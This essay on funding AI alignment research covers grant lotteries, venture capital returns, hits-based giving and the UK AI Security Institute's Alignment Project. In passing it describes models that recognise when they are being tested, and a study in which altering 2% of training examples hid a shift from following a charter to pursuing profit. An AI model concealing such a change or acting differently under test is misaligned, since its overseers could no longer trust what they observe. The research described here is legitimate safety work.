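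Goldberg and colleagues proved in a 2025 paper that, under the Swiss rule, a larger budget can lower an applicant's chance of funding. Suppose there is one grant and two proposals have intervals that cross the funding line, so each has a 50% chance. A second grant moves the line down, perhaps into a group of similarly rated proposals. If four more enter the draw, six proposals compete for two grants, and the chance for each of the original two falls to 33%.

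Their 2026 paper proposes a lottery in which the chance rises steadily with the score:

*p*ᵢ = *w* × *s*ᵢ + *b*

Here *s*ᵢ is the proposal's score and *w* sets how steeply the chance rises. The funder counts any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 1 as 1, and chooses *b* so that the chances add up to the number of grants. In one example with four proposals and two grants, the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. Under this rule, a small change in one score changes anyone's chances only slightly. A gentler slope makes the lottery more stable but gives more of the money to lower-scoring proposals.

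The 2025 paper's method, MERIT, compares the proposals' intervals with one another instead of with a funding line. One proposal is clearly better than another if its whole interval lies above the other's. With *n* proposals and money for *k*, the funder accepts any proposal that is clearly better than at least *n* − *k* others and rejects any that is clearly worse than at least *k* others. A computer sets the odds for the rest to maximise how many of the true top *k* the funder would pick, on average, if the real order were the least favourable one the intervals allow.

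MERIT uses only the order of the intervals, so it suits a funder that does not trust the numbers on its rating scale. The steadily rising lottery suits a funder that worries about a single reviewer deciding the outcome. An alignment funder might have both worries, but either method is harder to explain to a rejected applicant than drawing capsules from a bowl with equal odds.

### What so small a lottery changes

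The CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic figures imply that about 257 proposals entered draws and about 154 of them won. Compared with a strict ranking, the draws would on average have given at most 62 of the roughly 1,700 grants in the sample, or less than 4%, to different proposals.

By the SNSF's own model, even these changes slightly lower the expected quality of what it funds. In the medical panel, for example, the sixth proposal's estimated quality was a little higher than the ninth's. The SNSF therefore needs a reason other than expected quality to draw lots.

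The SNSF draws lots mainly to reduce bias. Matthias Egger, then president of its research council and one of Heyard's co-authors, argued that the draw is fair because it is blind. As in New Zealand, bias can still keep a proposal out of the draw, since the model corrects for members who are harsh to everyone but misses those who are harsh only to one kind of applicant.

The draw may also spare panels some debate. One panel member said that without it "you are really going to invent arguments to reject". Because the SNSF sets the funding line after the meeting, panels no longer have to debate which of several nearly equal proposals should win. But they still read, discuss and score the proposals, so the draw probably saves only a modest amount of time. In the consultancies' survey, 63% of panel members thought the new procedure as a whole used time efficiently.

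Under its 2025 guidelines, the SNSF can also skip the draw and fund none of the proposals that the ranking cannot separate. This avoids an arbitrary choice among them.

The evidence from the draws may be a more valuable by-product. The SNSF could compare the later work of winners and losers, as Barnett and colleagues did in New Zealand. With about 154 winners and 103 losers, it already has nearly enough cases to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, although the cases come from very different schemes and fields. The comparison would not show whether the panels' scores predict success, because the proposals in a draw all scored about the same.

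### A jury and a lottery side by side

The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, uses a design that could test this. Since 2017 it has awarded a small number of grants for unconventional ideas, with some winners picked by a jury and others drawn by lot.

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only for places that the panel's scores leave undecided, so a confident panel can eliminate the draw altogether. A funder can instead reserve a set number of places for a lottery in advance. The jury can still guarantee grants to its favourites, and a proposal it finds merely acceptable keeps some chance.

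The funder can then compare what the two groups achieve, which would test the jury's judgment directly. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues warn in *Research funder's handbook* that trying something new is a proper experiment only if the funder also plans how to learn from it. With only a few grants a year, the comparison would take a long time to give an answer.

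## Venture capital: when a few investments earn most of the return

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and eventually sell or lose them, so they usually find out what an investment was worth, which science funders seldom do. Their records show how unequal the results of risky projects can be and how good experienced investors are at picking the successful ones. Coefficient Giving has long compared its grantmaking to venture capital.

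### How unequal the returns are

*Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) describes a common rule of thumb that a third of a successful fund's investments fail, a third roughly return the money invested and a third do well.

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American startups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. Investors lost money on about 55% of them. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but that 6% produced about half of all the money that came back. The paper also cites similar figures from eleven early-stage firms. *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) quotes results from Horsley Bridge, which invests in other firms' venture funds, and Industry Ventures quotes Correlation Ventures' analysis of 21,000 financings.

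| Investments | Lost money | Biggest successes | Their share of the money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| US startups first funded 1985–2009 (Kerr and colleagues) | 55% | 6% returned over 5 times the cost | about 50% |
| Eleven early-stage firms (Kerr and colleagues) | 64% | 8% returned over 5 times | about 60% |
| Horsley Bridge, 1985–2014 (Koh and Othman) | no figure | 6% returned at least 10 times | about 60% |
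| Correlation Ventures, 2004–2013 (Industry Ventures) | 64% | no figure | no figure |

Some of this is guesswork. Outsiders learn what a startup is worth when it raises money, goes public or is acquired, and Cochrane (2005) notes that all three are more likely after good results. Startups that fail quietly can therefore be missing from the data. When an acquisition price was unreported, Kerr and colleagues assumed that investors got back 1.5 times their money. For startups that had raised nothing for three years, they assumed that investors got back a quarter of their money. Other assumptions gave similar results.

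The largest successes have recently become more important. ACME's *The Myth of the VC Power Law* counts 1,864 venture-backed companies that went public or were acquired between 2016 and 2025 at a value above $100 million. The 27 worth $10 billion or more made up 45% of the total value, up from 23% for companies of that size in the previous decade. These percentages use the values of whole companies, so they show how unequal the opportunities were, but not what any one fund earned.

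An investor's failure rate is a poor guide to their overall results. Kerr and colleagues compared companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with similar companies that did not. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the other survivors employed only two thirds as many as their own group had. Investors may have chosen companies that were going to grow anyway. Still, counting successes and failures, as Sempere did for the Long-Term Future Fund, would have wrongly ranked the venture-backed group lower.

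### What one firm's scores predicted

Kerr and colleagues also obtained private records from a successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Its partners had scored each startup when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, so the scores explained about 1% of the variation in returns. The startups that did extremely well had received similar scores to those that failed. Among angel investors, who invest their own money in startups, the correlation was below 0.1.

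This is about as weak as the link between NIH's percentile scores and results, and range restriction may again be part of the reason, since the partners had already turned away the startups they did not want. The firm's strong record suggests that it did something well, which could have been rejecting bad companies, attracting good founders or helping them after it invested. The 0.1 figure is also rough, because one or two enormous successes can change a correlation substantially when returns are this unequal.

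Venture investors have one advantage over NIH in that they can often see what became of the companies they rejected. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and by 2005 its stake was worth 320 times as much. Bessemer Ventures, which had turned Google down, now publishes a list of its missed opportunities. Union Square Ventures passed on Airbnb in 2009 because its partners could not picture air mattresses on living-room floors as a rival to hotels.

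### Power laws and unstable averages

Investors often describe such unequal returns with a power law. Above some minimum return *m*, the chance that an investment returns more than *x* times its cost is

P(return > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^(α − 1)

The exponent α determines how quickly large returns become rare. The smaller it is, the more unequal the returns.

Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, estimated the power-law exponent α at about 2.3. He worked as a data scientist at AngelList, a platform for investing in startups, and used data on 1,808 early investments made through it. He fitted the power law only to the investments that had gained value. With this exponent, 41% of the investments that reach any large multiple of their original value go on to reach twice that multiple, and 5% reach ten times it.

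The average return above the minimum is

mean = *m* × (α − 1)/(α − 2)

When α is 3, the mean is twice the minimum. At 2.3 it is 4.3 times the minimum, and at 2.1 it is 11 times. If α is 2 or less, the mean is infinite. A small error in the exponent can therefore make a large difference to the expected return. When α is between 2 and 3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and a single success can noticeably change the average of even a large sample.

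No real investment has an infinite expected return, since no company can be worth more than the whole economy. In practice, an exponent below 2 means the average return depends on successes so rare that most investors will never have one.

### Why unequal returns alone do not favour spreading money

Suppose that one investment in 100 is a hit, which returns 200 times its cost, and that the other 99 return nothing. Nobody can tell in advance which is which. The chance that a fund with *n* investments holds at least one hit is

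1 − 0.99^*n*

This is 18% for a fund with 20 investments and 87% for a fund with 200. Now give each fund $20 million to invest.

| | 20 investments of $1 million | 200 investments of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one hit | 18% | 87% |
| Expected number of hits | 0.2 | 2 |
| Return from each hit | $200 million | $20 million |
| Expected total return | $40 million | $40 million |

Both funds have an expected payout of $2 per dollar invested. The fund with 20 investments will probably lose everything, but a hit would pay it ten times as much as it would pay the other fund. An investor who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either fund. This is true however unequal the returns are, provided the mean is finite, because a portfolio's expected value is the sum of its investments' expected values.

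A funder therefore needs some other reason to diversify. It might not survive having nothing to show its donors, which has an 82% chance of happening if it concentrates its money. Larger grants might bring diminishing returns. Or, if a single successful method would solve the alignment problem, a second would add little, and the funder should prefer the 87% chance of at least one success. But the example assumes that a project with $100,000 is as likely to succeed as one with $1 million, and a research team with a tenth of the money may never get to the result.

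### The argument for backing every credible startup

Othman (2019), in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, advised investors to back every credible company at the seed stage, when a startup raises its first outside money. In his simulations of ten-year periods, fewer than 10% of investors beat an index fund of startups, even if they had some skill at picking.

His argument depends on an exponent below 2. With such an exponent, a larger portfolio tends to include a bigger best success, and the size of that success grows faster than the number of investments. The typical average return on *n* investments then grows roughly in proportion to

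*n*^(1/(α − 1) − 1)

If α is 1.9, making ten times as many investments raises the typical average by about 29%. Othman acknowledged in Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019) that under almost any other distribution, an investor who picks at random does not raise the expected return by making more investments.

Othman got the exponent below 2 by fitting a theoretical model of startup growth to AngelList's data. His direct estimate from data that also covered some investments after the seed stage was 2.3, which implies a finite mean. Using those data, he found that investing equally in everything would have beaten 66% of randomly chosen portfolios of ten investments, before fees. Random portfolios earn the same as the whole market on average, so diversifying doesn't raise the expected return. Most earn less than the market because a few earn far more, and the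 best of 50,000 typically returned about 19 times the money.

Koh and Othman examined the records of 10,665 AngelList investors. The median annual return was zero for those with five or fewer investments and 9.1% for those with more. Mean annual returns also rose with the number of investments, which they took as support for an exponent below 2. They acknowledged another explanation, that better investors may make more investments.

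Averaging annual returns also favours diversified portfolios. Suppose one investor has an even chance of quadrupling their money or losing it all over five years, while another is certain to double it. Both have the same expected value, but the first investor's annual return is either 32% or −100%, which averages −34%, while the second's is 15%. Mean annual returns would therefore tend to rise with portfolio size even if size made no difference to expected value. AngelList runs a fund that invests broadly in startups, so it had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

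Some investors may also have a lasting advantage that they would dilute by buying everything. Venugopal and Yerramilli, in *Seed-Stage Success and Growth of Angel Co-investment Networks*, found that angels with an early success later gained more and better co-investors and saw more deals. The other companies they had backed also became more likely to raise further money. These effects were stronger when the success was better evidence of the angel's ability. This is only modest evidence that some people are better at picking companies, because founders and other investors may be drawn to anyone with a famous success. Othman told Kauffman Fellows that his results are compatible with a few excellent investors soundly beating the index.

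An investor who wants to back every credible startup also has to decide which ones are credible. Othman said in the same interview that this is very hard when a company consists of two people, some slides and six months of part-time work. He later wrote in *Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?* (2025) that below some threshold of quality, broad investing is "no longer defensible" as a way to raise average returns. As of September 2026, his latest post on AngelList's blog was titled "The Impossibility of 'Indexing' Seed".

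### Paying in stages

Venture firms rarely pay the full cost of building a company up front. With staged funding, they pay for enough work to reach a milestone, such as a working prototype, and then decide whether to keep funding the company.

Kerr and colleagues show why this is valuable with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. On average it is worth $100, so an investor who pays for all of it expects to lose $10. Now suppose the investor can run a test first. One project in ten passes, and those that pass have a 10% chance of success, while those that fail the test have none. If the investor pays the $110 only after a pass, the expected gain before the cost of the test is

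0.10 × (0.10 × $10,000 − $110) = $89

The project is therefore worth starting if the test costs less than $89. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor gains by not spending $110 on each of the nine projects in ten that fail the test.

The test does not have to be perfect, but its value depends on which mistakes it makes. If it passed half of all projects, including every future success, it would be worth $45. If it passed only one in ten but stopped half of the future successes, it would be worth $39. When a few projects produce nearly all the value, missing half of the successes can reduce the test's value more than letting through five times as many projects.

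Staged funding also requires investors to be willing to stop funding a project. Kerr and colleagues observe that large companies struggle with this, partly because managers worry about their careers, and that organisations unable to end failing projects tend to begin safer ones. Venture firms often bring in a new investor at each stage so that an outsider assesses the company. But good companies may then find that money is scarce when they need the next payment.

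Investors who rely on early tests also favour work that they can test cheaply. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that as some kinds of startup became much cheaper to launch, investors gave small sums to more companies and abandoned more of them. Investors also put a smaller share of their money into complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less.

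An alignment funder could easily repeat this pattern by favouring control research over long-term theory. Coefficient made part of its grant to Resolution conditional. This makes sense only if the conditions distinguish promising work from work that is merely easy to measure.

### Letting one enthusiast decide

Many venture firms let a single enthusiastic partner approve an early investment. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms, and 35 replied. At the seed stage, 60% of these firms let one partner go ahead whatever the others think, and another 30% allow it unless someone vetoes it. At the next stage, only 20% use such a rule, and most firms require a majority or a consensus. The firms say they use the early rule to "catch outliers", according to *Catching outliers*, a later version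 of the paper.

Malenko and colleagues explain why this could work. Suppose a startup's value is the sum of five unrelated qualities, such as its team, technology and market, and each partner can judge one of them. If the qualities follow a bell curve, a startup with an outstanding total is usually good at everything. For example, the chance that all five qualities are at least one standard deviation above average is about 70 times the chance that at least one of them is five or more above.

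With a power law, the opposite is true. If each quality's distribution has a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2.3, the chance that one of the five alone reaches 100 is about 1.3%, but the chance that all five reach 20 is only 1 in 290 million. An exceptional startup will usually look exceptional to one partner and mediocre to the others, so a majority vote would reject it.

In a numerical example, five partners choose 25 investments. The chance that at least one returns ten times its cost or more is 55.7% if one partner's support is enough, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% if all five must agree. These figures come from a model that assumes the quality of investments is heavy-tailed. The survey shows that firms use the one-partner rule, but not that it raises their returns.

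Wang's result on papers with one enthusiastic reviewer concerned typical citation counts, so it does not contradict this. An alignment funder that wants rare, very large successes could reserve some money for proposals with one strong supporter and later compare their results with those of the proposals that had the best average scores.

The rule works only if the partners want roughly the same thing. In the model, partners who gain privately from particular deals push through poor ones, and a majority vote then works better. Venture partners share in their fund's profits, which limits this problem. But a grant reviewer may gain when a school of research they favour grows, and lose nothing if the project fails.

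People may also vote differently under a new rule. Draper Fisher Jurvetson had missed many companies that later succeeded, so it introduced a rule that one partner's yes was enough to commit the firm's money. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) uses this case to introduce its finding that a new voting threshold may not have the intended effect. For example, a partner might become slower to say yes under the one-vote rule.

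### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that charitable funders should think similarly to venture capitalists, an approach he called hits-based giving. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. Both have the same expected value, so he considered them equally good. He was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the possible benefit was large enough.

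He gave three reasons to expect that the best grants would often be risky:

- A few risky grants in the past had enormous effects. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farming research that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill.
- Philanthropists don't have to make a profit or justify their choices to a wide public, so they are well placed to support ideas that companies and governments avoid.
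- Venture capital and similar businesses already earn most of their returns from a few successes.

Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for hits should study a field deeply, look for important and neglected problems, and consider the best and worst things a grant could plausibly do. It should not require strong evidence, expert agreement or a high chance of success. He was also willing to take advice from friends, because the people whose judgment he valued most were often his friends, but he wanted staff to disclose these relationships and seek out opposing views. Malenko's model suggests that such relationships are a serious risk for a funder that lets one enthusiast decide, though the model concerns private gain and not friendship as such.

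The funder's current statement, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is somewhat more cautious. Coefficient suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to prefer less risky grants in some cases. Coefficient also names failures as well as successes. It was an early supporter of David Baker's work on protein design, before he won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Its funding for gene drives against malaria has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

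Such examples cannot show whether the approach works, since a funder who makes enough grants will have some successes by luck. Karnofsky acknowledged that famous cases may mislead if people forget the failures. Peter Hurford, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a better test, which was to add up the successes of the ten largest foundations over 25 years and divide by their total spending. He offered to pay someone to do it, but by August 2017 the project had stalled because most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants.

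### How far the comparison with venture capital holds

There is only indirect evidence that the value of research projects is as unequal as venture returns. Citations to NIH-funded work were lopsided, but they measure attention rather than how much the work helped anyone. In alignment, the value of one project may also depend on others. A training method and a monitoring tool might prevent a disaster only when people use both, in which case it would make little sense to credit the success to either one alone.

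Grantmaking's lack of prices weakens the comparison with venture capital, as it does the comparison between grant lotteries and index funds. Othman (2025) studied more than 6,000 first funding rounds from 2015 to 2021. Of the startups in the most expensive tenth, 55% later raised money at a higher share price, compared with 48.5% of the rest, and returns of ten times or more had no clear relation to the original price. Founders of promising startups apparently charged investors enough to cancel most of the advantage of picking them. Promising research teams don't charge grantmakers extra, so backing every credible project is a worse strategy for a grantmaker than for an investor.

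Venture investors also learn from a company's valuation, which is set each time new investors buy in and again when the company is sold or listed on the stock market. Alignment grants never produce such a valuation. Coefficient says in its statement that it does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. This is a sensible precaution, but it could exclude the alignment problems that still have no test.

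Finally, a startup's shareholders can lose only what they invested, but a grant can leave the world worse off than if the funder had done nothing. An alignment project might speed up the development of dangerous AI, or produce a safety test that gives people false confidence. In the earlier example with one hit in 100, each failure loses only the grant money. If one of those failures did as much harm as the hit did good, the expected benefit would be zero, even before subtracting the money spent.

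The one-enthusiast rule is particularly risky when projects can do harm. Suppose ten grantmakers assess a harmful project, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for an excellent one. The chance that at least one of them supports it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A majority would support it only about once in 7,000 times. The same problem arises if the ten work for separate funders, because an applicant can keep asking until one says yes. The veto that some venture firms allow would stop more of these projects, but it would also let one sceptic block an unusual idea that was worth funding.

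## The Alignment Project: sixty grants spread across many approaches

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, opened a fund called the Alignment Project to researchers worldwide. By February 2026 it had chosen 60 projects in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields, with about £27 million to support them.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

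The fund started with £15 million, which was a lot for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then Transformer's main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Later contributions brought the fund's total to £27 million (about $36 million), less than a quarter of what Coefficient gave Resolution. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists backers including public bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and AI companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

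AISI's *How to apply* describes the selection:

1. Applicants send an expression of interest. Assessors judge whether the idea is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver.
2. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor", an expert whom AISI assigns to them.
3. A panel independent of the sponsors assesses the full applications. Each backer may also score them by its own criteria.

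More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, turning down about 87% of applications at the first stage but only 41% of the shortlist. The published timetable left one week between the deadline and the shortlist. As in New Zealand, the first and quickest round of assessment decided most outcomes, and different assessors might have shortlisted many other projects.

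Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and most projects were expected to last between six months and two years. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, some of it in computing credits. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, so that it doesn't pay for work that isn't done. This may be hard on independent researchers without savings.

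Almost seven months passed between the fund's opening and the announcement of its winners, compared with 12 days for Coefficient's grant to the mathematics institute. The government had promised a second round for summer 2026. But by August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

### Two projects with different ideas of what to fix

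LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to develop a system called Scientist AI. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The system tracks where its training data came from and how trustworthy each source is, which should help it separate facts from opinions and avoid copying bad behaviour. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue goals, since a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone.

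The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues study the rules around an AI system. They use mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that people who follow their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. They are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also study what a system should remember. A developer can make an AI system forget something, which an employer cannot do to an employee, and this may offer new ways to influence the system's behaviour.

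Scientist AI could fail if useful systems turn out to need goals. That would not harm the economists' project, which could fail if AI systems do not respond to incentives as the models predict. Funding both gives a funder some protection if either one fails.

### The argument for spreading money

If a funder knew that one approach would remain the best however much it had already spent on it, it would put its whole budget there. Alignment funders do not know this, and the low agreement among reviewers in the *TASTE* study suggests that asking more experts would not settle it. But, as the example of the two venture funds showed, not knowing which approach is best is not enough reason to diversify if each extra pound achieves as much as the last.

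Diminishing returns change this. Suppose the first £1 million spent on one approach has a 5% chance of solving a problem, and a second £1 million would raise that chance to 8%. Another approach has a 4% chance with its first £1 million. The funder should give the second million to this other approach, even though it is less promising, because a 4% chance is worth more than an extra three percentage points.

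A funder that needs only one approach to succeed has a better chance if the approaches are unlikely to all fail for the same reason. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, made a similar case when the company joined the programme, saying "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

### How approaches fail together

Suppose a funder supports ten approaches, each with a 5% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

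1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Now suppose all ten depend on one assumption, for example that future AI systems will work much like today's, and that this is as likely to be false as true. If it is false, every approach fails. Each must then have a 10% chance when the assumption is true, to keep its overall chance at 5%. The chance of at least one success is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 33%

The funder can do better by backing five approaches that need the assumption to be true and five that need it to be false. Five approaches then each have a 10% chance of success whether or not the assumption is true, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

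| Number of approaches | All independent | All need the same assumption | Half need it true, half need it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 41% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 65% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 93% |

The gap is small with ten approaches but grows as the funder adds more. If all the approaches share the assumption, the chance cannot exceed 50%, and most of the money for the last thirty approaches is wasted. The expected number of successes is the same in every column, but approaches that share an assumption tend to succeed together.

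The less likely a shared assumption is to be true, the more it lowers the chance that at least one approach succeeds. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being true, and each approach still has a 5% chance of success overall, the chance that any of ten approaches succeeds is only about 10%.

### Choosing projects by what they assume

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) proposed that funders look at these assumptions directly. One is about how similar future AI will be to today's, which divides researchers who experiment on current systems from theorists. Others are about whether people should spell out what they want or let an AI system learn it from examples, and whether it is safer to build one large system or many separate parts that check one another.

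Krakovna thought a line of research was worth having if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose theoretical work was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also mentioned a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check as an interesting idea for grantmakers.

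Suppose a funder backing the ten approaches that share an assumption can afford an eleventh. Another approach that relies on the same assumption, with the same 5% chance of success, would raise the chance of at least one success by only 1.7 percentage points. An approach that works only if the assumption is false, and has a 3% chance overall, would add the full three points, because it can succeed only when all the others fail. The funder should choose it for the added coverage, even though it is less likely to succeed.

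AISI's published criteria would favour the 5% project. AISI judges each proposal on its merits and welcomes work that fills gaps in knowledge, but its criteria don't cover what a proposal assumes or whether other projects share those assumptions. The programme seeks variety mainly by drawing on different academic fields. AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups research questions by discipline so that specialists can quickly find those in their field.

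A researcher's field is only a rough guide to their assumptions. An economist and a computer scientist may both expect future AI to resemble today's, and another computer scientist may disagree. The next table gives one interpretation of the assumptions that four of the funded projects depend on.

| Project | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | A system with little tendency to pursue goals can still be useful |
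| Rules and memory for AI systems (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | AI systems respond to incentives roughly as economic models predict |
| More predictable training (Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford) | Developers who can predict where training will end up can steer it towards safer models |
| Test awareness (ELLIS Institute Tübingen) | Researchers can detect when a model knows it is being tested, and can correct for it |

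These assumptions differ a good deal, but all four projects also depend on AI companies having the time and will to use the results. Adding more fields would not reduce the risk that companies lack either.

### Testing a shared assumption

A funder can also pay someone to test whether an assumption is true. In the example above, a conclusive test would let the funder put all ten projects on the correct side, raising the chance of at least one success from 41% to 65%. Even if the test cost as much as one project, the remaining nine would give the funder a 61% chance.

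The test-awareness project might do this for the many alignment researchers who rely on tests that models may recognise. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) says the grant will pay five researchers to work on the problem full-time for two years. They plan to publish tools to measure and reduce test awareness.

An early result from work funded by the Alignment Project casts doubt on another widely used assumption. Developers cannot show a model the right behaviour for every situation it will meet, so some hope to instil good motives in advance through alignment midtraining. Before they train the model to be an assistant, they train it on many documents about the principles it should follow.

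In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried this with the made-up job of choosing which ship to send on a trading run. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

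The team repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still answered questions about the charter much as before, so a developer who only talked to the model would have missed the change.

Midtraining also carried over poorly to the two charter rules, out of seven, that the worked examples left out. It raised the model's compliance with those rules from 19% to 53%, and a second model's from 26% to 37%.

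Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than those described in public sources. The shipping task is also far simpler than the situations that worry alignment researchers. Still, a funder with several projects that rely on midtraining now has a reason to check how much each project would lose if midtraining proved this fragile.

### When several parts must all work

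The discussion so far applies to problems where one success is enough. The search for a single method that makes AI systems safe fits that description fairly well, but some problems have several parts that must all be solved.

Suppose a company can safely use a powerful AI system only if it has a good training method, a reliable monitor and a sound way to test both. Each has a 50% chance of being ready in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three will be ready is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If all three depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and are certain to work when it is true, the probability is 50%. A shared assumption therefore helps a funder that needs every part to succeed, although it would hurt a funder that needed only one success.

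This funder still has to spread its money, but across the three parts. With six projects that each have an independent 50% chance of success, it could fund two attempts at each part. Each part would then have a 75% chance of success, and all three would succeed with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. If it spent everything on six attempts at the monitor, it would have no chance of a complete solution.

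The parts also have to work together. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is little use if the best training method produces models that reason without writing anything down. A funder who picked each project for its unusual assumptions could end up with three successful methods that cannot be used in the same system.

The Alignment Project aims to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that do not try. Achieving either goal might be enough for a moderately capable system. With a much more capable one, a monitor might be reliable only if training had already made dangerous attempts rare, in which case both the training and the monitor would have to work.

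### Whether smaller grants achieve more per dollar

There is little evidence on how returns diminish in alignment research, but other sciences offer some. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, examined 374 Canadian university researchers with grants from the same national agency. They assumed that a researcher's output *I* depends on funding *F* as

*I* = *aF*ᵇ

If *b* is below 1, returns diminish, and a researcher with twice the money produces less than twice as much. Splitting one grant equally between two similar researchers multiplies total output by 2^(1 − *b*). Applied to the estimates of *b* in the paper, this gives:

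| Field | *b* for papers | Effect of splitting on papers | *b* for citations | Effect of splitting on citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | 0.40 | +52% | 0.76 | +18% |
| Chemistry | 0.84 | +12% | 1.14 | −9% |
| Ecology and evolution | 0.39 | +53% | 0.73 | +21% |

Fortin and Currie also looked at exceptional work, which matters more when payoffs are heavy-tailed. Two researchers with average grants together produced 20% more highly cited papers than one researcher with a grant twice that size. The single researcher's most cited paper had, on average, 14% fewer citations than the pair's most cited paper. Researchers whose grants grew did not reliably produce more than before.

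These averages overstate the case for small grants. None of the three estimates of *b* for citations differed clearly from 1, the value at which output per dollar doesn't depend on grant size. Grants below roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year also seemed to make little difference. Among biologists with grants above that level, *b* for papers was 0.98, so the number of papers rose almost in proportion to funding.

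A wider review, *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019), found a pattern similar to the Canadian averages. It examined 92 papers, 19 of which compared grant size with researchers' performance. In 17 of these, larger grants brought no benefit, worse results or diminishing returns above some threshold. The other two found that more money was associated with better results, but did not check whether the benefit diminished as grants grew.

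The threshold varied widely. At one NIH institute, extra money brought only modest gains above about $250,000 to $300,000, and average output fell above about $750,000. At another, returns to basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million. The average Alignment Project grant, about $600,000, might be too large judging by the first institute's results but well within the useful range judging by the second's. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, and that the best size depends on the field.

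Nearly all this evidence comes from counting papers and citations, mostly from biomedicine and North America. These measures can undervalue novel work, and they do not show whether a method would keep a powerful AI system under control. In most of the studies, funders had also chosen how much to give each researcher, so differences in ability or in the cost of the work may explain part of the results.

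### Grants too small to be useful

Some alignment questions cannot be studied cheaply. Baines and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with 12 billion to 110 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They also tried a model with 4 billion, but no amount of midtraining they tested changed its behaviour. A team that could afford only the small model would have learned almost nothing about how midtraining affects larger ones.

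When projects need a minimum amount of money to work, spreading funds across many of them can lower the chance that at least one will succeed. Suppose an approach has a 10% chance of success with £4.5 million but only a 0.5% chance with £450,000. Ten small grants to independent approaches of this kind would give about a 5% chance of at least one success, half the chance from a single large grant.

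AISI can reduce this problem by offering computing credits, and according to its programme website, it may go above £1 million in some cases. But many of its projects are theoretical and mainly need people's time. A funder could reasonably make small grants for theory and much larger ones for experiments on big models.

### When researchers agree for good reason

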